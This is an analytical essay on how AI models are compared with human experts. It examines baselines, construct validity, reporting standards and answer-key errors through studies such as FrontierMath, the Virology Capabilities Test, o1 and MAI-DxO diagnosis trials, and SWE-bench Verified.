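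### People and models working together

If experts now use models in their daily work, a test of unaided experts measures a way of working that is becoming less common. In *Position: AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that most benchmarks leave people out and so steer developers towards replacing human workers. A joint test would reward models that help people, and directly measure whether a model is helpful and whether people can follow its reasoning. They also expect such tests to be harder and more realistic.

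The score of experts working with a model is difficult to interpret by itself. Suppose experts score 70% alone and 82% with a model, and the model scores 85% alone. The experts did better with the model than without it, but they made its answers worse, perhaps by overruling it when it was right. A useful study needs all three scores. It also needs a fair number of participants, because some people are much better than others at judging when to trust a model, and researchers have to repeat it when a new model appears. These requirements are a large part of why developers test models alone.

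Testing people and models together can't always replace comparing models with unaided experts. Someone who wants to know whether a model could do a job unsupervised still has to test it without an expert to correct it. The joint test is more relevant to an employer who plans to keep the experts and give them the model.

### Which human score counts

The o1 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes a test of tacit knowledge in biology, the practical know-how that laboratory workers tend to acquire through experience. The median expert scored 57%, the experts' consensus answers scored 80%, and the o1 models scored between the two. Whether o1 outperformed experts on this test therefore depends on whether the baseline is the median expert or the consensus.

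OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both baselines. The median is the natural choice for someone deciding whether to ask the model or a single biologist. The consensus fits better if the alternative is a team whose members check one another's work, as they would in many laboratories. Pooling the biologists' knowledge makes sense if the aim is to find out what human expertise can achieve, even though the model gets no such help. A group of biologists differs from 64 runs of one model because its members have learned different things.

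Average scores are hard to compare when the experts answer different questions. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing simple averages with psychometrics, the statistical theory behind human exams. These methods estimate each question's properties as well as each test-taker's ability. In the simplest such model, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

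Suppose an expert and a language model both have ability 1. The expert gets only hard questions, with difficulty 1, and scores 50%. The model gets the same questions plus an equal number of easy ones, with difficulty −1, on which it has an 88% chance of success. It averages 69% and appears to lead by 19 points, even though the two are equally able. The formula corrects for this by accounting for difficulty, but it assumes that the same questions are hard for both. Models used to fail at counting tasks that people found trivial, so evaluators should check that assumption before they put people and models on one scale.

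The validity of a comparison also depends on how skilled the people are that the model has to beat. IBM's Deep Blue became known for beating Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, while a system could pass the "human" level on SuperGLUE by beating crowdworkers. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework uses percentiles of skilled adults. A system is "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms everyone. By this definition, a model that beats the median PhD holder in that person's own field is competent but not yet expert.

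In their 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and compare an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Their most demanding profile requires a score at the 99th percentile in all ten. This sample suits general faculties but would be a poor choice for a specialist subject. If one adult in 500 is a trained virologist, for example, the person at the 99th percentile on a virology test may not be a virologist.

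Comparing a model with top experts also requires a large sample. If a study recruits five experts at random, the chance that at least one is in the top tenth of the profession is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A 95% chance requires 29 experts, or 299 for the top hundredth. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Few studies of specialists are likely to be large enough to show that a model is "superhuman" as the 2023 framework defines it, but they can much more easily support a claim about the average expert.

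### Construct validity

Even a perfectly fair comparison shows only who is better at the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They check, among other things, whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, whether the scores agree with those of similar tests, and whether the scores predict how people later do outside the test.

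*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives an example of poor coverage. Students take the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score therefore won't predict how well the model handles large numbers. The AIME is fine as a contest for students, but presenting the score as a measure of mathematical ability in general is misleading.

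Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 specialists recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
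| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

A claim that a model beats people needs both a human baseline and a measure of uncertainty. If the two practices were unrelated, only about 23 of the 445 papers (5%) would have both. The true number could be higher, since careful researchers may tend to do both. The review also found that nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed, which makes it difficult to say what a higher score would show.

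The exact percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers conference papers, many about benchmarks that developers may never cite in an announcement. A benchmark that only ranks models against one another doesn't need a baseline, so a missing one isn't always a fault. But 16% is too far below good practice for disagreement among reviewers to explain the gap.

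Benchmarks and human exams both leave out parts of the job, but a good score is better evidence of the missing skills in a person than in a model. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* summarises the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that when a person performs one sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume they can perform many others, but we can't assume the same of a machine. A medical licensing exam, for example, contains no patients, yet society relies on it to help decide who may treat them. It is a good indicator of clinical skill in people because the training that prepares them for it usually includes years in hospitals, where they also learn to take a history and notice that a patient looks ill. A model can pass the exam without that training.

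Brooks's argument applies with some force to reasoning models, whose training concentrates on problems with checkable answers. It shows that an exam designed for people can't establish that these models have the other skills, not that they lack them. Working differently from a person doesn't show that a model lacks a skill either. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a network that adds numbers by a method no human uses. The network can add if its method works on numbers it has never seen, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums. The important thing is how far the ability extends, which researchers can measure.

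Ivanova advises using many tests with different content and formats. Success on 20 varied tests of logical reasoning is much better evidence of the ability than success on one, because a shortcut that works on one test is unlikely to work on all 20. Varied tests help less with coverage, since 20 written tests still leave out whatever can't be tested in writing. A claim that a model is better at a scientist's whole job would need evidence from the job itself.

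### What reporting standards require

Readers can check whether a comparison is valid only if evaluators publish how they ran the test. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria. It requires evaluators to describe the human participants and explain how the human test differed from the model's. Evaluators who have no human baseline should say why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. Evaluators should also state what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they committed to that criterion before the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later reporting scheme, lists running a pilot and calibrating baselines among the steps to complete before the evaluation starts.

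In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. None of the three included a sample question from the tests, a full account of how the developer prompted the model, or a description of a result that would have changed its conclusions.

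The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison with experts is relevant to whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Reed and colleagues' own chart shows how hard it is to add a baseline afterwards. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to choose a single one, which is considerably easier. The chart's caption discloses this mismatch. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the single-answer test. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The two versions had slightly different questions, but differences of 24 and 15 points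 are larger than many of the leads over experts that companies have announced.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could recruit three unmotivated graduates, give them five minutes per question, and still receive full marks for its account of the baseline if it described all of this accurately. The description would at least let readers see that the comparison had little value.

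## Studies in which experts took the same test as the model

Few studies have given experts the same questions as a model and published the test conditions. The results of the best-known ones range from a near tie in mathematics to a gap of more than 60 percentage points in medical diagnosis. Some of this variation comes from who the experts were and what they were allowed to look up.

### FrontierMath: forty people and an afternoon

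In 2025, FrontierMath contained 300 problems, from upper-undergraduate exercises to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, held a competition at MIT that year to find out how well people do on it. About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Each had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong undergraduate competition record. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150.

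Epoch AI gave the same problems to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on its medium reasoning setting.

| Solver | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

o4-mini's lead over the average team comes to little more than half a problem, and Epoch AI calls the two roughly equal. Most teams solved between three and six problems, so the strongest did slightly better than the model. At least one team also solved each of the five problems that o4-mini solved. Fifteen problems therefore defeated everyone, and the whole comparison depends on the other eight.

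Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, and no mathematician knows the current work in every field that FrontierMath covers, so it chose 23 problems to suit the people it had recruited. Seven were general problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI thinks that if breadth counts, models had very likely already surpassed people on the full benchmark.

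None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI would have preferred teams made up entirely of experts, but on most teams about half the members were undergraduates. A team without a topologist had little chance on the topology problems, however well its members reasoned. The average of 19% is therefore probably lower than a team with specialists in all four fields would score.

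The scoring may have lowered the 19% further. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one point for a general problem, and a bonus point for each field in which they solved anything. A team that wanted the prize therefore had reason to spend time on hard problems in several fields, whereas the 19% counts every problem equally.

The pooled score of 35% counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, which makes up for the missing specialists. But it's too generous to the humans, because on problems where every team had the right specialist, people got eight attempts and o4-mini got one. That is like comparing a pass@8 with a pass@1. Epoch AI thinks the fairest human score for the competition lies between the two figures, at around 20 to 30%. o4-mini's 22% is within that range.

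Epoch AI also wanted a baseline for the full benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty.

| Tier | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 17% (4 problems) | 20% |
| 2 (graduate) | 13% (3 problems) | 40% |
| 3 (research) | 70% (16 problems) | 40% |

Epoch AI multiplied the human success rate in each tier by that tier's share of the full benchmark and added up the results. The human scores rose because the competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. The average team went from 19% to about 30%, and the pooled score went from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI used these adjusted scores to estimate that the human baseline on FrontierMath is "somewhere between 30-50%".

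Epoch AI then gave a good reason to doubt its adjustment. The same calculation predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it had scored 19% when Epoch AI ran that test earlier. The most likely explanation is that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most problems in those tiers.

There were also very few problems. The three in Tier 2 determine 40% of the adjusted score, so each is worth about 13 points. Epoch AI's percentages are consistent with o4-mini having solved one problem in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and two in Tier 3. In that case, the two Tier 2 problems supplied 27 of its 37 points. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor as o4-mini's, the human baseline would be about 15 to 27%. That range isn't reliable either, because people and models may find different problems easy, but it shows how uncertain the 30 to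 50% estimate is.

Epoch AI thinks people could well have done substantially better with more time. Each team had less than 12 minutes of competition time per problem, although its members could work on several at once. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI also warns that the problems don't directly represent mathematical research.

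The design can therefore show that a small reasoning model did about as well as a talented mixed team with one afternoon, but not how the model compares with specialists who have several days. Epoch AI expected models to clearly exceed the 30 to 50% range by the end of 2025. It has since corrected many FrontierMath problems, so later scores aren't directly comparable with these.

### Virologists on questions from their own specialties

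The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners released in 2025, tests the tacit, practical knowledge that virologists use in the laboratory. Each expert answered questions in their own specialty and could use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties.

Matching questions to each expert's specialty avoids an objection to OpenAI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, where chemists may have had to answer physics questions. But it also means that experts take different tests, some harder than others. This makes the 94% figure, which compares o3 with each expert in the area they know best, more informative than the two averages.

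That figure puts o3 above the 90th percentile, which is the "expert" level in Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, though only for this one test. The figure is also imprecise, because a person who answers only a few questions gets a noisy score. Suppose each expert answered 20 questions and all the experts were equally able, with a true score of 22% (both assumptions are invented). By chance, 5 to 10% of them would still match or beat a model with a true score of 44%. The few virologists who matched or beat o3 may therefore have been no better than the rest.

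An average of 22.1% sounds terrible for specialists, but the scoring rule explains much of it. A question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select every correct one and no others. There is no partial credit. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is p⁵:

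- experts: p⁵ = 0.221, so p is about 0.74
- o3: p⁵ = 0.438, so p is about 0.85
- guessing: 0.5⁵ = 0.03

On these assumptions, the experts judged about three in four statements correctly and o3 about 17 in 20. o3's lead is 11 points per statement but 22 points per question, so scoring twice as high as the experts did not require knowing nearly twice as much. Assuming independence is crude, because someone who misunderstands an experiment will probably misjudge several statements about it, but the general effect is real.

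The scoring rule applied to o3 as well, so it can't explain why o3 outscored the experts. One possible explanation is that specialties are broad, and a virologist may never have used a particular technique. If that is why the experts did badly, o3 has wider practical knowledge than most individual specialists. The experts may also have been in a hurry, in which case their score of 22.1% understates what they know.

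Competent virologists may also disagree about some of the answers. On practical matters, the answer key partly reflects the judgement of the people who wrote and checked the questions, and a specialist from a different laboratory may have good reasons to do things differently. Researchers could investigate this by showing the experts the key afterwards and asking whether they accept it. If the experts usually accepted it, the low score would reflect gaps in their knowledge or slips, but if they usually objected, it would partly reflect disputed answers in the key.

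The test doesn't measure laboratory work. A virologist whose experiment fails can repeat it with one thing changed or ask a colleague to look at it, and probably solves many problems that way. o3's score still makes it more plausible that a model could give useful advice to people with less training. Laboratory trials with novices test that possibility directly.

### o1-preview on written medical cases

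Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the largest collection of comparisons with physicians, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science* in April 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments, five of which used written cases. Their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". For the journal, they removed "superhuman" from the title and the main conclusions and added that the model hadn't always improved on its predecessors.

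One experiment used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The journal publishes them as clinicopathological conferences, in which an expert works through a real patient's puzzling history and test results before learning the diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. o1-preview, the early version of o1, produced a differential diagnosis, or ranked list of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and came first in 52%. On 101 of the cases, o1-preview beat physicians from an earlier study.

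Some of these cases may have been in o1-preview's training data. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff (79.8% and 73.5%) and found no significant difference. However, those percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 23 percentage points, so memorisation could have raised the earlier score considerably without producing a significant difference.

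Three of the other experiments produced these scores:

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning in writing (perfect scores) | 20, in four stages | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Choosing treatment and next steps (median score) | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosing unpublished cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The physicians in the first row are attending physicians, who are fully qualified. Residents, who are still training in their specialty, earned 16 perfect scores out of 72. The physicians in the other two rows could use conventional resources such as internet searches.

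The main weakness of all three comparisons is that the physicians took the tests in earlier studies. For the new study, two physicians graded o1-preview's answers with no human answers mixed in, so they presumably knew they were grading a model. Even honest graders can be stricter or more lenient than the people who applied the same rubric a year or two earlier.

This matters most for the treatment cases, where the gap is 55 points. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the study, argues that this gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". GPT-4's scores give some reason to agree. o1-preview beat GPT-4 by 47 points on the treatment cases but by only 5 on the unpublished diagnostic cases. o1-preview may have been that much better at choosing treatments, or its graders may have been more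 generous than GPT-4's. Regrading a sample of the old answers, mixed in with o1-preview's, would help settle this. Grading seems unlikely to explain all 55 points, but it could easily explain some of them.

The creators of the diagnostic cases never released them publicly, so contamination is unlikely, but there are only six cases. Brodeur and colleagues estimate o1-preview's lead over the physicians at 20.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9. o1-preview also did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous enough that a doctor must consider them even when they are unlikely. Given these two results, the abstract's claim that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments" is too strong.

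Most of the "hundreds of physicians" in the claimed baseline come from an experiment in which 553 practitioners, including 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. In that experiment, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and clearly better than the clinicians on one estimate, the probability of heart disease after a test. The comparisons with the largest gaps included far fewer physicians, with 46 on the treatment cases, who had no access to GPT-4, and 25 on the unpublished diagnostic cases.

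### o1 on emergency-department records

In the sixth experiment, physicians and the model did the same task for the same study. Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose patients who were admitted to hospital after coming to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period. The final analysis covers 76 of them. Two attending physicians and o1 each read the patient's record as it stood at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each wrote a differential diagnosis at every point.

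Two other physicians had already read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and decided on the final diagnosis. They then graded the differentials without knowing who had written them. To disguise the source, the team extracted the diagnoses with a text-matching rule, used a language model to spell out abbreviations, and put all the lists in the same format, with at most five diagnoses each. An emergency physician compared 100 of the reformatted lists with the originals and found one error. When asked whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

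The scores below show how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is much better evidence than the written cases. The patients were a random sample of admissions, the records were as untidy as hospital records usually are, and the graders couldn't favour either side. TechSpot's *A harvard study shows AI model can outperform physicians* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved with treatment and then got worse. The doctors suspected the medication was failing. The model noticed a possible history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and this proved to be the explanation.

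The 76 patients are a reasonable sample, but two physicians are too few to establish how well the profession does. On arrival, o1 was right in 51 cases, Physician 1 in 42 and Physician 2 in 38. By admission, the figures were 62, 60 and 53, so the physicians differed from each other by seven cases, while Physician 1 trailed o1 by only two. A third physician might have beaten o1 at admission, although beating it on arrival would have taken someone considerably better than either of these two.

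Their specialty may also matter. Both were internists, a sensible background for difficult diagnoses but not the usual one for assessing patients as they arrive. Each wrote more than 200 second opinions from text alone, for patients they had never met. At the later two points, they and o1 could also read the treating doctors' notes, including their assessments. The experiment therefore tested how well o1 gives a second opinion on a record written by other doctors, not how well it would have examined the patient.

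Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond diagnosis, emergency doctors often have to focus on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. They call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for prospective trials, in which researchers follow patients from the start of their care. They note that the study used only text, whereas clinicians can see an X-ray or hear how distressed a patient is.

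Outside experts mostly praised the research and were more critical of how others described it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, calls the paper excellent. But he considers the press release too optimistic, because it said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions" when the task was to write second opinions. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* reports that Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, felt "a little bit queasy" about how people might use the results and said that nobody should conclude that doctors are unnecessary.

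A study from the same month reached a less favourable conclusion about differential diagnosis. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) reports that researchers tested 21 language models on standardised cases and found that they did relatively well on the final diagnosis but consistently poorly on the differential. The two studies used different cases and models, and how researchers grade a differential may explain part of the disagreement. In the emergency experiment, a list earned a high score if any of its five entries was right or nearly right, so a model could do well and still leave out diagnoses that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

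### MAI-DxO and the doctors who couldn't search

Microsoft has reported a much larger lead over doctors. Its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a harness that makes a language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the favoured diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others for mistakes. Microsoft AI announced the system in 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The preprint describing it, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), reported that it diagnosed 85.5% of 304 NEJM cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for doctors.

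MAI-DxO started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, whereas o1-preview read the whole case at once. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If the file didn't include a requested test, the Gatekeeper generated a plausible result, because the reply "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one. Physicians checked 112 of these judgments and disagreed with five, so grading errors can't explain a gap of 66 points.

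The 21 doctors, from the United States and Britain, used the same Gatekeeper through a text chat. They had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each completed about 36 of the 56 most recent cases. MAI-DxO's score is for all 304 cases, but this doesn't give it an advantage, since the AI systems tended to do better on the 56.

Other conditions did hurt the doctors. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because they might have found the published cases. It set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can normally look things up, consult other doctors and refer a difficult patient to a specialist. In this test, a family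 doctor who suspected a rare cancer couldn't send the patient to an oncologist, as they usually would.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026 with a smaller gap. The figures below for that version come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on NEJM cases | 85.5% | 83.2% |
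| Generalist doctors on NEJM cases | 19.9% | 36.1% |
| Doctors' aids | none | reference materials |
| MAI-DxO on emergency cases | not tested | 80.3% |
| Generalist doctors on emergency cases | not tested | 46.8% |

The most important change is that the doctors could now look things up. Tabletowo's *Czy AI zastąpi lekarzy?*, a Polish news article on the study, reports that doctors scored 36% with the internet and medical literature and 22% without them. The score without aids is nearly the same as in 2025. If the doctors and cases were otherwise comparable, access to reference material explains about 14 points of the 16-point rise in the human score.

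The rules therefore accounted for part of the 2025 lead, which fell from 66 points to 47 when they changed. MAI-DxO was about 4.3 times as accurate as the doctors in the preprint and 2.3 times as accurate in the article. Tabletowo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, described the tool as up to four times as accurate as a doctor. That fits the result for doctors who couldn't look anything up, but not the result for doctors who had their usual references.

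Even 36% might be slightly too high as a measure of the doctors' own ability, because they could have found a published case by searching the internet, unless Microsoft prevented this. The models had a similar advantage on any cases in their training data. In the 2025 study, most of the 56 newest cases were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the older ones. The newer models in the 2026 study may have been trained on more of the cases.

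Adding 325 emergency cases made the test more representative. Nori and colleagues had pointed out that NEJM picks its cases for being difficult and instructive, and that none of the patients turns out to be healthy. MAI-DxO's performance on common illnesses was unknown, as was how often it would diagnose disease in healthy people. The emergency cases come from a database of hospital records, and the doctors did better on them, which narrowed the gap to 34 points. But all of these patients had been admitted to hospital, so the study is still little evidence of how MAI-DxO would handle a healthy person with a headache.

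Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying models, not the panel. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% by itself with a simple prompt. MAI-DxO raised that to 81.9% with one panel, and to 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel and another chose the best diagnosis. The highest score therefore comes from comparing several simulated panels with one doctor, although a single panel would have won by almost as much. The newer results are similar for GPT-5, which scored 78.9% by itself and about four points more with MAI-DxO, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. This suggests that the 83.2% is for GPT-5. The panel helped some other models more. GPT-5.5 rose from 72% to almost 87%, as Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46% to nearly 69%. On the emergency cases,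 the panel made little difference to either GPT model.

Microsoft also claims that MAI-DxO saves money, but in 2025 the most accurate version did not. It scored 85.5% and ordered tests worth $7,184 per case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963. A cheaper version scored 79.9% and ordered $2,396 worth. For the 2026 study, IBTimes UK reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' did. These figures are estimates from price lists, not savings that any hospital has made.

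The comparison group remains the biggest limitation. UA.News notes that specialists or whole teams usually handle cases as complex as NEJM's, and that the 2026 study included neither. Nori and colleagues argue that no single doctor could be expected to master all of these cases, and ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or a hospital team. The right comparison depends on the setting. In a remote clinic with one generalist and no specialist to call, 36% may be a realistic baseline. In a large teaching hospital, the alternative to MAI-DxO is a group of specialists who can examine the patient, and how they would have scored on this test is unknown.

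Microsoft plans to try the system at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the records for the o1 study. Patients who consent will use it alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### The 90% human score on Humanity's Last Exam

Articles about Humanity's Last Exam often compare a model's score with a human score of about 90%. No published study appears to have given people the questions and reported a result near that number.

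The exam has about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and nobody has expert knowledge of them all. The 90% figure could therefore only describe a large group of specialists who each answered questions in their own field.

The idea may come from the way the exam was made. Experts submitted each question with its answer, so at least one person believed they could answer it. But people who write a question have an advantage over colleagues who see it for the first time, and even a perfect specialist would lose marks if the answer key contained errors.

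Measured scores on comparable tests give little support to an expert score of 90% on Humanity's Last Exam. Experts in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set of GPQA questions, and virologists scored 22.1%, under a strict scoring rule, on questions matched to their specialties. Specialists might do better on Humanity's Last Exam, but they haven't been tested on it, so neither a score of 50% nor one of 95% shows whether a model is better or worse than human experts.

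## Audits of questions, answer keys and scoring conditions

Errors in an answer key prevent even a perfect solver from scoring 100%. If the key to a test of 100 short-answer questions is wrong on 8 of them, someone who answers every question correctly will score 92%.

If eight of this test's 100 keys are wrong, as estimated, a model that scores 97% has matched at least five of them. The estimate may be too high, or the model may have learned the wrong keys from the test itself or from other material with the same mistakes. Guessing could help a little if the questions were multiple-choice, but a solver who knew the other 92 answers and guessed among four options on these eight would still average only 94%. By the same logic, GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond suggests that at most about 4% of that test's keys are wrong, unless the model guessed well or had learned some of the wrong keys.

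### How wrong keys distort a comparison

Let e be the share of answer keys that are wrong, a the solver's accuracy on correctly keyed questions, and m the share of wrong keys that the solver's answers match. The solver's score is then (1 − e)a + em. In the invented example below, experts get 80% of the correctly keyed questions right, the model gets 90%, and 8% of the keys are wrong.

| On the eight questions with wrong keys | Experts | Model | Model's lead |
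|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side matches the key | 73.6% | 82.8% | 9.2 |
| Only the model matches it, on all eight | 73.6% | 90.8% | 17.2 |
| Only the experts match it, on six | 79.6% | 82.8% | 3.2 |

With a perfect key, the model would lead by 10 points. The result in the second row could occur if the model's training data included the test, and the result in the third if the question writers made a mistake common in their field. Errors in the key can therefore inflate a model's lead or hide most of it.

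Wrong keys also account for a growing share of a model's failures as the model improves. A model that gets half of the 92 sound questions right fails the other 46, plus the eight with wrong keys. If it gets 98% of the sound questions right, it fails only about two of them, so wrong keys account for about four-fifths of its failures. An audit of the questions that the best models fail will therefore find many errors even in a fairly good benchmark.

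### FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI repeated its original estimate that 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty and said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). Eight months later, it released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, which left 338. Tier 4, the hardest tier, had errors in 19 of its 50 problems (38%).

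A perfect solver would probably have scored between 58% and 100% on the first version. A problem with a missing condition is faulty, but solvers may still read it as its author intended and give the expected answer.

The errors weaken some conclusions that Epoch AI drew from the first version. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI estimated that more attempts would not raise this above 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for current models. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none. This result could mean either that the problems were too hard or that their answer keys were wrong. Epoch AI later found errors in about 43% of the problems in these tiers, so some of those it considered out of reach probably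 went unsolved because of errors.

The competition at MIT may have had errors too. o4-mini and all eight human teams failed to solve the same 15 of its 23 problems. If the competition had errors at the same rate as the benchmark, about ten of its problems were faulty, but a problem that nobody can get right doesn't favour the model or the humans.

### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench is a family of programming benchmarks in which a model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature from the project's history. The model must write a change that passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. These tests come from the people who made the original change and sometimes reject other changes that work equally well.

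OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reported a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

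In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gives the function another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra functionality. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, for example, while the tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven had other problems.

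The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. If the other 362 problems are sound, 16% of the benchmark is flawed, and a solver without inside information might score no higher than around 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

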